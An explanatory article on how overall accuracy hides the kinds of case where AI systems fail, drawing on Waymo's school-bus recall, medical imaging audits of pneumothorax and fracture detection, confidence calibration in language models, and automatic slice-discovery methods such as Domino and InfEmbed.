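# Where AI systems fail within a task they seem to master, and how they could disclose it

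## What a hidden competence boundary is and why an average conceals it

An AI system can score well on a task overall but do much worse than that score suggests on some recognisable kind of case. The line between those cases and the ones it handles well is its *hidden competence boundary*. The boundary is hidden because the overall score averages all the cases, and because the system's answers tend to look the same on both sides of it. The best-documented examples come from medical imaging. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, show a related pattern.

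Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Yet in autumn 2025 some of these cars drove past stopped school buses. They slowed or stopped for the bus, as the law requires, but then set off again while its red lights were still flashing.

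Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars already had a feature to stop them getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classed a waiting car as an obstruction to the bus it was waiting for, so the car moved off. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It had updated every car by mid-November 2025, but most of the violations came after that, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator has opened a query into whether the fix was adequate but has not yet made a finding.

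The 95% figure is not strictly an average that includes the bus encounters, because it counts crashes, and passing a stopped bus is a traffic violation. The recall report counts citations rather than encounters, so the failure rate at stopped buses is unknown. Still, nobody could have guessed from the headline figure alone that school buses were a problem.

A *subtype* is a recognisable kind of case within one task, such as a stopped school bus within the task of driving. A *weak subtype* is one on which a system does much worse than its overall score suggests. Medical researchers have an older term, *hidden stratification*, for the condition of the data that lets this happen. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses it to mean that a dataset contains unlabelled subtypes on which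 a model's performance may differ. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours, central and peripheral ones, and a model trained and tested on that single label gets one score for all of them. In the paper's starkest case, a model for spotting collapsed lungs did far worse on patients who had no chest drain, the tube that treats the condition.

Uneven ability in AI is popularly called "jagged intelligence", a term the researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in July 2024. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, suggests that he was probably influenced by the "jagged technological frontier" that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had described the year before. That phrase mostly concerns differences between tasks, whereas a hidden competence boundary lies within a single task.

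### The arithmetic of an average

Overall accuracy is the sum, over all subtypes, of each subtype's share of the cases times the accuracy on it:

$$A = \sum_k p_k a_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of subtype $k$, $a_k$ is the accuracy on it, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose a system answers 60% of cases correctly in a weak subtype that makes up 5% of its cases, and 98% of everything else. Its overall accuracy is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.961, or 96.1%, which is 1.9 points lower than the 98% it would have scored without the weak subtype. On a test of 500 cases, chance differences in which cases are drawn can move a score like this by about 1.7 points either way.

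Of 1,000 cases, the system gets 39 wrong, and 20 of those errors fall among the 50 cases of the weak subtype. So 5% of the cases produce just over half of the errors. The error rate for the weak subtype is 40%, twenty times the 2% rate for the rest.

The weak subtype lowers the overall score by its share of cases times the gap in accuracy, here 0.05 × 0.38. When the share is small, even the largest possible gap lowers the score only a little. A system that got every case of the weak subtype wrong would still score 93.1% overall.

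The average can also mislead anyone comparing versions of a system. Suppose an update raises accuracy on the common cases from 98% to 99% and lowers it on the weak subtype from 60% to 45%. The overall score rises from 96.1% to 96.3%, and a developer who looks only at that number will release the update as an improvement.

The subtypes' shares in the test may also differ greatly from their shares where people use the system. If the weak subtype makes up 30% of the cases at a hospital or office, the original system's accuracy there is 86.6%, although the system is unchanged. For a person whose cases all belong to the weak subtype, it is 60%. Rare cases can also be the ones that matter most. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite the rough medical truism that serious diseases are less common than mild ones, so a small weak subtype may account for a large part of the possible harm. Individual users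 need reliability on the case at hand, but they typically see a coarse signal of overall quality, as in the economic model Gans (2026) presents in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*.

### Weak subtypes, scattered failures and inconsistency

An average can also conceal errors that don't belong to a weak subtype. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. There is also an intermediate possibility, and a single benchmark shows all three.

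*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent language models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and each model answered each question six times. The researchers had picked questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but the distribution of the failures is more informative.

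Some of the failures fall into categories that people can name. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and miscounting objects alone for 23%. "Counting things in pictures" is a weak subtype in the full sense because a user can recognise such a case before asking and decide to count the objects themselves.

Within the families, though, the failures were scattered. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others in its family. Among the twelve best models, in most families where a model failed at all, it had trouble with just one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while all the models together gave only 11 wrong responses to the other three variants combined. Something about that variant is hard for language models, but nobody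 has said what, and a person looking at the four questions would have no reason to distrust that one. Whether failures look scattered therefore depends partly on what the observer can recognize. Some may belong to weak subtypes that nobody has named yet, and the same errors can show a pattern when grouped broadly (pictures) but none when examined closely (this picture).

A model can also get the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others. Kelly and colleagues also scored the models on whether they got all four variants right on four runs each. Roughly half of the loss on this stricter score came from questions the models failed on all six attempts, and the other half from questions they failed only sometimes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) writes the same split as error = bias² + variance, where bias is the systematic part of the error and variance is the part that changes between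 attempts.

Detecting inconsistency and detecting a weak subtype take different experiments. Repeating one question exposes inconsistency. Exposing a weak subtype takes many similar questions grouped by some feature, and the grouping works only if a person or program has identified the right feature. Repetition can also mislead, because an answer that never changes may be wrong every time. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested AI coding agents, which edit software on their own, on 50 tasks each. Llama 4 consistently reached a wrong result on 33 of the tasks, and GPT-5 did so on 19.

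### Why the failure is silent

A program that reads X-rays returns a label and a number whether or not it used a sound method to find the disease. A language model returns fluent text. A mistake doesn't change the form of the output in either case.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested whether a user could tell right answers from wrong ones by the text alone. They used 3,019 short answers that Apple's on-device language model had given with high stated confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong. For each answer they recorded 15 features visible in the text, including its length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. A classifier trained on these features separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Apple's model is small, with about 3 billion parameters, and much weaker than the leading systems, so the result may not apply to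 them.

Evidence on stronger models is more limited. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. An AI judge labelled these answers but not the correct ones. If Anthropic's models hedge just as often when they are right, their hedging doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

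### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

The obvious remedy is for the system to give its confidence in each answer. That confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a system gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. *Discrimination* is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). When every right answer is paired with every wrong one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. For example, if a system gives three right answers at 90%, 80% and 60% confidence and two wrong ones at 70% and 50%, the right answer has the higher confidence in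 five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same measure applies to any score that ranks cases, such as a diagnostic program's estimate of how likely a patient is to be ill, where it compares ill patients with healthy ones.

If the earlier system with 96.1% accuracy states 96.1% confidence on every case, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it is overconfident on the weak subtype, where its accuracy is 60%. Calibration over all cases is an average, so it can conceal a weak subtype just as accuracy does. If the system instead states 60% confidence on the weak subtype and 98% elsewhere, it is perfectly calibrated both overall and on each side of the boundary, and its AUROC rises to 0.74.

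Measured values are often lower than that. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 questions without supplying a definition that might bear on the answer. The model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.617, and disagreement among ten repeated answers did no better, at 0.616. Pandey and colleagues found that Apple's small model had an average stated confidence of 98.8 out of 100 on factual questions and an AUROC of 0.47, so it failed at both calibration and discrimination. Calibration has improved in newer and larger models. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 and found that discrimination had also improved on simulated customer service, but not noticeably on a benchmark of general assistant work.

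*Abstention* means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when confidence falls below a threshold. It depends on discrimination, and good overall calibration is not enough. The system in the example could set its threshold at 90%. If it reports 60% confidence on the weak subtype and 98% on all other cases, it hands over the whole weak subtype, answers the other 95% of cases and gets 98% of those right. If it reports 96.1% on every case, it is still calibrated overall, but it hands over nothing.

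Disagreement among a model's repeated answers can serve as the signal instead of a stated confidence. Pandey and colleagues had Apple's model answer each question several times and abstain when the answers disagreed, which raised accuracy on the questions it did answer from 43% to 83%. The method required more computing and produced fewer answers. Because it detects only inconsistency, it misses a weak subtype where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

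### Four forms of disclosure

There are four ways for a warning to reach the people who use a system. The collapsed-lung program can illustrate them all.

| Form | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case-level flag | A warning attached to one answer | "No collapsed lung found; low confidence in this result" |
| Subtype-level disclosure | A general statement that names a kind of case on which the system is unreliable | "Often misses a collapsed lung when no chest drain is in place" |
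| Abstention | No answer, or a referral to a person | "Not assessed; a radiologist should read this image" |
| Standing document | A description of the system that its developer publishes and updates | A page giving accuracy separately for patients with and without a drain |

A flag or an abstention can work without anyone knowing why a case is hard, so these are the only forms of disclosure that can help with scattered failures. They require confidence estimates that tend to be lower when the system is wrong. A subtype-level disclosure doesn't need these estimates because the user recognises the cases it covers, but someone must first have identified and named the weak subtype. It can also reach people before they rely on the system, so they can plan around the weakness.

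Whether a standing document discloses results for a particular subtype depends on the rows its developer chose. Waymo's public safety page sorts crashes into types such as intersection, pedestrian and cyclist, but has no row for school buses. School buses appeared as a weak subtype in the recall report, after the company's field monitoring had detected a first incident and its engineers had investigated a rise in similar ones.

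A *self-report* is a flag or disclosure that the model produces. To flag an answer, the model needs only some internal signal that the answer is less reliable than most. To disclose a subtype, it would have to identify what its failures have in common, including failures that nobody has pointed out to it.

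## Audits of medical imaging systems

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured hidden stratification by re-examining several medical datasets for the different kinds of case grouped under a single label, such as "hip fracture". They published a short version in 2019 and a longer one in 2020, which adds experiments on ordinary photographs. Several later audits use their methods.

### Three ways to look for weak subtypes

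The first method, called schema completion, is to list the subtypes before looking at any results. A specialist decides which subtypes matter and labels the test images accordingly, and the developer then computes a score for each subtype. A professional body could agree on a list so that every developer reports the same subtypes. But a list can only include subtypes its author thought of. Labelling everything is expensive and sometimes impossible, and a new treatment can make the list out of date.

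In error auditing, a specialist instead looks through the model's false alarms and missed cases for anything that appears more often than expected. Nobody has to foresee the subtype, and only suspicious groups need new labels. But the specialist has to notice the pattern, and a rare subtype may produce only two or three errors, too few to stand out even if the model fails on that subtype nearly every time.

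In algorithmic measurement, a program groups the images, usually by clustering them according to the model's internal features. A person still has to inspect the clusters and work out what the images in each one share. Clustering also won't separate two subtypes that the model represents in much the same way.

### Why some subtypes are weak

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed four reasons a model may do badly on a subtype. The subtype may have few training examples, its labels may often be wrong, or its visual signs may be subtle. Or the other cases may contain a *spurious correlate*, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but isn't what makes it right. A model that relies on such a feature does badly on cases that lack it.

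The researchers could test the first two causes by experiment on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained a network on the broad classes and checked its accuracy on each narrow one. In some broad classes, accuracy on the worst narrow class was more than 30 percentage points below accuracy on the class as a whole. When they shuffled the narrow labels at random, the variance between groups fell by 66% on average, so chance doesn't explain most of the differences.

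Next, the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphin photographs from the training set. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell from 69% to 65%. Wrong labels had a similar effect. When they gave a quarter of the mountain photographs a random wrong label, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, but accuracy on the broad class that includes them fell only five percentage points.

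The medical datasets were not manipulated in this way, so the causes there are a matter of interpretation. The first dataset came from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, where a hip-fracture model had an AUROC of 0.994. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real fractures it detected, was 98.1% overall but 90.0% on subtle fractures and 91.1% on cervical ones, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up only 13% of the 643 fractures in the test, but the percentages imply that they accounted for about seven of the roughly 12 that the model missed.

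Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the model detected 95.7% of subtrochanteric fractures, which occur further down the bone and were rarer still. The gap also depended on the measure. The model produces a score, and its developer chooses a threshold above which the program reports a fracture. The weak subtypes did not differ significantly from the rest in AUROC, which ignores the threshold, but they did in sensitivity at the chosen threshold, which determines whether a patient's fracture is reported.

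A model trained on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", had an AUROC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 on images containing metal implants and 0.76 on degenerative joint disease. Rarity doesn't explain this gap, because degenerative disease was the most common of the three subtypes the researchers had labels for, and metalwork was the rarest. Joint wear is often hard to see on an X-ray, unlike metal. It was also labelled less reliably. The original radiologists had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter to the patient's care. For the same reason, they think this particular weakness would do little harm.

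### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A more worrying result concerns collapsed lungs in CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. One is pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model that reproduced a well-known earlier system, and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. For the same study, each pneumothorax in the test set was then labelled as having a drain or not.

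| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Sensitivity when half of the negative films are cleared | Share of the model's alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% | – |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 99% | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 85% | 60% |

Drains were present in 80% of the cases, so those cases dominated the overall score. If all three AUROCs had been calculated with the same negative films, the overall figure would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91. The negative films therefore probably differed, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

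Doctors put in a drain to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) they have already diagnosed, so patients with drains don't need a program to find it. Patients without drains include some who haven't been diagnosed, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. The model did best on the patients with drains, who had the least to gain from it. Checking that the test set resembled the hospital's real patients would not have caught the problem, because most real X-rays of the condition show drains.

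Spurious correlates can also be invisible to a person looking at the image. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained models on 17,587 X-rays. They found that the models could identify the type of scanner perfectly and could often predict whether a doctor had marked the order "priority". Their fracture model had an AUROC of 0.78. This fell to 0.67 on a test set that balanced fracture risk across patient traits, and to 0.52, about chance, when they balanced hospital variables as well.

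Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested whether a program could have found the drains. They sorted the pneumothorax films by the model's internal features using k-means, a simple method that groups points around a chosen number of centres. They tried two to five clusters and looked for pairs with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the films in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster, so someone browsing the two would have had a good chance of noticing the drains.

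The method failed on MURA. Metalwork made up 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and degenerative disease made up 12% and 8%. These differences are too small to identify either subtype without already knowing to look for it. The success on drains is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers already knew to count drains. Later work on slice discovery, the automatic search for coherent groups of failures, has to find them without that knowledge.

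### What a prepared list missed

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports a second, fuller audit of the Adelaide hip model. It compared the model with five radiologists on 400 X-rays, half of them showing fractures. The model's AUROC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. Results on fracture subtypes that a radiologist had listed in advance showed nothing obviously wrong. The model's AUROC was 0.964 for subtle fractures and 0.984 for cervical fractures, the subtypes on which it was weak in the earlier study, but this smaller test contained only nine subtle and 23 cervical fractures.

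The radiologist then went through the model's errors and noticed that abnormal bones kept appearing, a pattern the prepared list would not have revealed. Six of the 400 images showed Paget's disease, which distorts the structure of bone, or a badly deformed hip joint. The model got three of the six wrong, compared with 2.5% of all images. Three out of six is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%, and the auditors picked out the group because it contained errors, which exaggerates the rate. They present the finding as a lead for further testing, and it is useful as one because a hospital could tell its doctors to double-check the model on patients with Paget's disease.

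The auditors also tested the model on 81 images from Stanford University's hospital in California. It still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.980, but at the threshold set in Adelaide its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75%, so it missed ten of the 40 fractures. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4% but caused more false alarms. A hospital could not have learned from a published AUROC that the original threshold would miss a quarter of its fractures. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) argue that developers and the hospitals using a system should share responsibility for this kind of checking.

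### A product trained on 124 findings

If missing labels cause the problem, more labels might prevent it. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* using Annalise CXR, a commercial program trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, including chest drains. A model that learns "drain" and "pneumothorax" as separate labels should be less likely to confuse them.

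Three specialist radiologists labelled 2,557 X-ray studies for pneumothorax and for features that might act as spurious correlates. For simple pneumothorax, the ordinary form, the results were:

| Group | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All patients | 0.981 |
| No chest drain | 0.986 |
| No air under the skin | 0.983 |
| No fractures or removed ribs | 0.979 |
| Not upright during the X-ray | 0.968 |

The large gap in CXR14 between patients with and without drains does not appear here. The program scored at least 0.995 in every group on tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form that pushes the heart and windpipe to one side, though there were only 49 such cases.

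The study is good evidence that a program can detect untreated pneumothorax well, but weaker evidence that the 124 labels are the reason. Seah and colleagues point out that the lowest score came from patients who were lying down or half-sitting, the only group in the table without its own label in training. But pneumothorax is also harder to see in those patients, and the study had no comparison model trained without the extra labels. The test images came from the same population as the training images, so testing on them could not reveal a failure like the one at Stanford. Annalise.ai, the program's maker, funded the study, and nine of the 11 authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. One of the other two was Luke Oakden-Rayner, who led the original hidden-stratification study.

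The study also used a preset list of subtypes that did not divide pneumothoraces by size. An independent Danish study, *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools* (2023), tested four products on 2,040 patients, including a later version of Annalise's. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the products were significantly less sensitive to small pneumothoraces. *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, from the Radiological Society of North America, includes the X-ray of a 78-year-old man whose doctor wanted to rule out a pneumothorax. He had a very subtle one at the top of the right lung. Three of the products missed it, and the fourth detected it only on its high-sensitivity setting.

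### Small collapses and small bleeds

The clearest measurement of the effect of size comes from *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026), a Tokyo study that tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID on X-rays of emergency and intensive-care patients lying on their backs. Each patient also had a CT scan within six hours. CT shows air that an X-ray may hide, so the researchers could count pneumothoraces that a radiologist reading the X-ray might also have missed.

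The program detected 61.0% of the pneumothoraces. It found 97.4% of those more than 35 millimetres deep and 44.9% of the smaller ones. Its sensitivity was 69.5% in the upper part of the lung and 37.5% in the lower part. Chest drains made no visible difference, as 45% of the detected cases and 42% of the missed cases had one.

The subtype this product detects poorly is mostly the less dangerous one. Doctors can often leave a pneumothorax of 35 millimetres or less to heal under observation, while larger ones may need a drain. The overall sensitivity of 61% therefore understates how well the program finds patients who need urgent treatment, whereas the overall score on CXR14 made that model look better than it was. Working out which way an average misleads requires some knowledge of what happens to each kind of patient.

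A much larger audit found a similar pattern in the detection of bleeding in and around the brain. Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance evaluation of a commercial deep learning model*, audited a program that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for this task. The audit covered 101,944 head CT scans from 17 hospitals, according to Willemink (2026), in *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*. The program's *specificity*, the share of patients without a bleed whom it correctly cleared, was 97.6%. Its *sensitivity*, the share of bleeds it detected, was much lower for bleeds under 10 millimetres, older bleeds and those confined to one compartment of the head. Among bleeds outside the brain tissue, Chavoshi and colleagues found that it detected 77% of those limited to the brain's outer curve, against 93% of those that also extended along the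 membranes between parts of the brain.

Human readers also find these tiny bleeds difficult, so a radiologist would expect a program to struggle with them. Few would expect the failure involving chest drains, where a program overlooks a collapsed lung because the patient has not been treated for it.

### Choosing a product by its average

Hospitals usually choose between several products, which differ a lot. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) describes a British comparison of nine programs with the CE mark, which is required for sale in the European Union. Katrina Nash of Oxford University Hospitals and colleagues ran all nine on the same 394 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 93.9% and sensitivity from 54.3% to 92.5%, so the least sensitive program missed nearly half of the pneumothoraces. Some of the spread may come from the thresholds,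 which vendors can vary. The published figures could help a hospital avoid the worst product. But they are averages over all the X-rays, with no breakdown by pneumothorax size, position or presence of a drain, so the hospital can't work out from them which patients the best product misses.

The product with the best average might even be a poor choice for many of those patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the model with the best average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That figure, which is easy to misread, comes from *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, in which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how the accuracy of many models in one setting relates to their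 accuracy in another.

In one study of chest X-rays, researchers trained 1,800 models on four public datasets to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Models that did better on the original data generally did better on the new X-rays, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used a program to search the new X-rays for a large subset on which this relationship reversed. It found 55,000, about three quarters of the total, on which models with higher original accuracy tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.60.

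The 75% in Ghassemi's statement is this chest X-ray result. The 6% comes from a non-medical test of recognising objects in sketches. For slides of possible tumours, the subset was 25% of the images from one hospital and 40% of those from another.

A correlation gives the direction of a trend but not its size. Overall accuracy on the new films still rose with original accuracy, so the gains on the remaining quarter must have outweighed the losses on the other three quarters, making them at least about three times as large per film. The best model may therefore have been only slightly behind on most of the 55,000 films. The search was also designed to find the reversal, although Salaudeen and colleagues checked it on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the films that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so hard cases alone don't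 explain the reversal.

The subset also doesn't match a weak subtype that a doctor could recognise. An uncommon category of lung-lining abnormality appears somewhat more often in it than in the full set, but most of what its members share has no name, so the subset would be of little use in a warning. The result is a reason to test several candidate products on local patients, subtype by subtype, before choosing one.

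### Models that explain their answers

The programs described so far return a label, a score or a coloured patch on the image. Vision-language models, which take an image and reply in text, can add an explanation. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five such models yes-or-no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays. For each finding, they used 432 images that showed it and 432 that didn't.

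Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces. In their explanations, HuatuoGPT often wrote that the "lung fields are well-expanded", and Qwen described the sign of a collapsed lung before stating that it was absent. Qwen's average confidence on the pneumothorax questions was 97.6%, but it was right only half the time. Rewording the question didn't help, and a version of Qwen ten times larger found only 19 of the 432. Both smaller models also scored zero on a second dataset in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax by hand.

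However, the overall accuracy of these two models already showed they were unreliable on X-rays, at 53.4% and 51.8% on questions where guessing gives 50%. MedGemma-4B, the most accurate of the five at 69.8%, is a better example of a hidden boundary. It detected 95% of the cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, but only 38% of the pneumothoraces. Even the atelectasis result is misleading, because the model also reported the condition in 68% of the images without it. All five are small open models, and the leading commercial systems may behave differently.

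Kale and Bajwa trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. It could detect pneumothorax even when applied to models that never reported one. Those models therefore contained some information about the condition that did not reach their answers. A better-trained model might be able to use such information to report the failure itself, or at least to lower its confidence.

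### From missed findings to harm

All of these audits are retrospective. Researchers ran a program on stored images and counted its errors, but did not measure whether those errors would harm patients. A missed finding harms a patient only if the doctor also misses it or trusts the program over their own reading, and the resulting delay makes a difference. The model that did badly on patients without drains might have done no damage in a hospital where a radiologist read every film promptly, but it might have done a great deal in one that used it to decide which films to read first.

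Nakamura and colleagues had six doctors read X-rays before and after seeing the program's output. With its help, trainee doctors raised their sensitivity to large pneumothoraces from 71.4% to 88.9%. Neither they nor the specialists improved significantly on small ones. So a program with a serious weakness on one subtype still helped less experienced readers with the cases that mattered most. But the test differed from clinical practice because the doctors knew they were in a study, pneumothoraces were unusually common, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

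The selection of cases can also exclude the patients a hospital would most want to know about. The Tokyo researchers needed each pneumothorax to stay the same size between the X-ray and the CT scan, so they left out 22 of 136 because doctors had inserted a drain in the meantime. This rule was sensible for measuring size, but it excluded people whose condition was serious enough to need treatment within hours.

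Another difficulty is that Chavoshi and colleagues took their reference labels from radiologists' written reports, with some manual checking. Using reports makes it possible to audit 100,000 scans, but if the radiologist and the program both overlooked a bleed, the audit may count the scan as correctly cleared. This method is therefore worst at detecting the errors that both make, which are the ones most likely to hurt someone.

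A randomised trial, planned as a follow-up to the 2022 hip audit, could measure what happens to patients, but its main result would also be an average. Six of the 400 images in the audit's reader study showed abnormal bones, so a trial would need thousands of patients to provide much evidence about people with Paget's disease.

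## Automatic searches for failing subgroups

In several of these audits, a radiologist found the weak subtype by reading through a model's errors. Slice discovery groups cases automatically, but a person still has to work out what the cases in each group have in common.

The search is simplest when each case comes with recorded facts. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) examined a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its program, Slice Finder, builds groups from facts such as "sex = male" or "education = doctorate", so every group has a name from the start. The program then compares the model's average loss, a measure of error, inside and outside each group. The loss was 0.35 overall but 0.56 for people with doctorates, who were about 400 of the 30,000 people in the data.

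A chest X-ray usually comes with no record of whether the patient has a drain, so a program has to form its groups from the image itself. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define this harder problem formally. The program receives a trained model and a set of labelled cases. These should be held out of training, because a model gets most of its training cases right. A subtype $S$ counts as weak if

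$$\text{accuracy inside } S \;<\; \text{accuracy outside } S - \varepsilon$$

The user chooses the margin $\varepsilon$, which was 10 percentage points in the experiments. The program returns several groups. It succeeds if every weak subtype has a group that is pure enough, meaning that more than a chosen share of the group's members belong to that subtype.

A useful group must be coherent and have a high error rate, and either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a group made up of all the model's errors has an error rate of 100%, but its members may have nothing else in common.

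### How Domino works

Domino first converts each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. For photographs, the embeddings come from CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures and their captions, rather than from the model under test. CLIP also converts phrases into embeddings, so a photograph of a snowy street ends up near the words "snowy street". For X-rays and brain-wave recordings, the researchers used similar models trained on medical reports.

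Next, Domino sorts the cases with a mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points. If it used only the embeddings, it might return a coherent group, such as all the pictures of snow, on which the model does perfectly well. So it also uses each case's correct label and the model's prediction, and looks for the groups that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

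Here $z_i$ is the embedding of case $i$, $y_i$ is its correct label, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction and $S_j$ is group $j$. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count. With a high value, each group contains one type of error, such as false alarms, but its images may look less alike.

Finally, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. For a group of cars at night, this removes most of what is typical of cars and leaves what is typical of night. Domino then picks the phrase that best matches the result from thousands of candidates.

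Real datasets don't come with a list of the model's weak subtypes, so Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 settings they had created, each with at least one known weak subtype. Some subtypes were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and others lacked a spurious correlate that the model could rely on elsewhere. Domino identified 36% of the weak subtypes, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On photographs, its top description was the subtype's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the cause of the weakness.

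Domino therefore missed almost two thirds of the subtypes. Some misses may be less serious than they look, because a trained model can have weak subtypes besides the planted one, and a search that found one of those instead was counted as a miss. The researchers therefore also simulated models whose errors were random outside the planted subtype. But a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a model has no weak subtypes, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that it could give developers a false sense of security.

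### Errors with a common cause

Two images can look alike and fool a model for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, instead group errors that are "wrong for the same reason", which they trace to the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, relies on *influence*, an estimate of how much the loss on a test case $z$ would change if the developer removed a training example $z'$ and trained the model again:

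$$I(z', z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ describes how the loss on one example changes as the model's weights change, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss around the current weights. The formula avoids retraining the model once for every example. Each test case gets a list of influences, one per training example. InfEmbed compresses each list to about 100 numbers and then applies k-means, the method that had separated X-rays with and without drains.

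InfEmbed was more precise than Domino on Domino's planted subtypes in eight of nine combinations of data type and cause. It can also identify the training examples that most hurt the model's performance on a group. In one test, the researchers added a marker to the training X-rays of children in mid-puberty, so that a model estimating bone age would rely on it. About 80% of the most harmful examples for the worst-performing group had the marker.

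Errors with a shared cause don't always form a group that people would recognise. In a test on ordinary photographs, InfEmbed grouped vine snakes with analogue clocks. The most harmful training images all contained clock hands, which the model had apparently confused with thin snakes. A developer could use this to correct the training data, but a warning about "vine snakes and clocks" would seem odd to users. InfEmbed also requires the model's weights and training data, which a hospital buying a product is unlikely to have, while Domino needs only the model's outputs.

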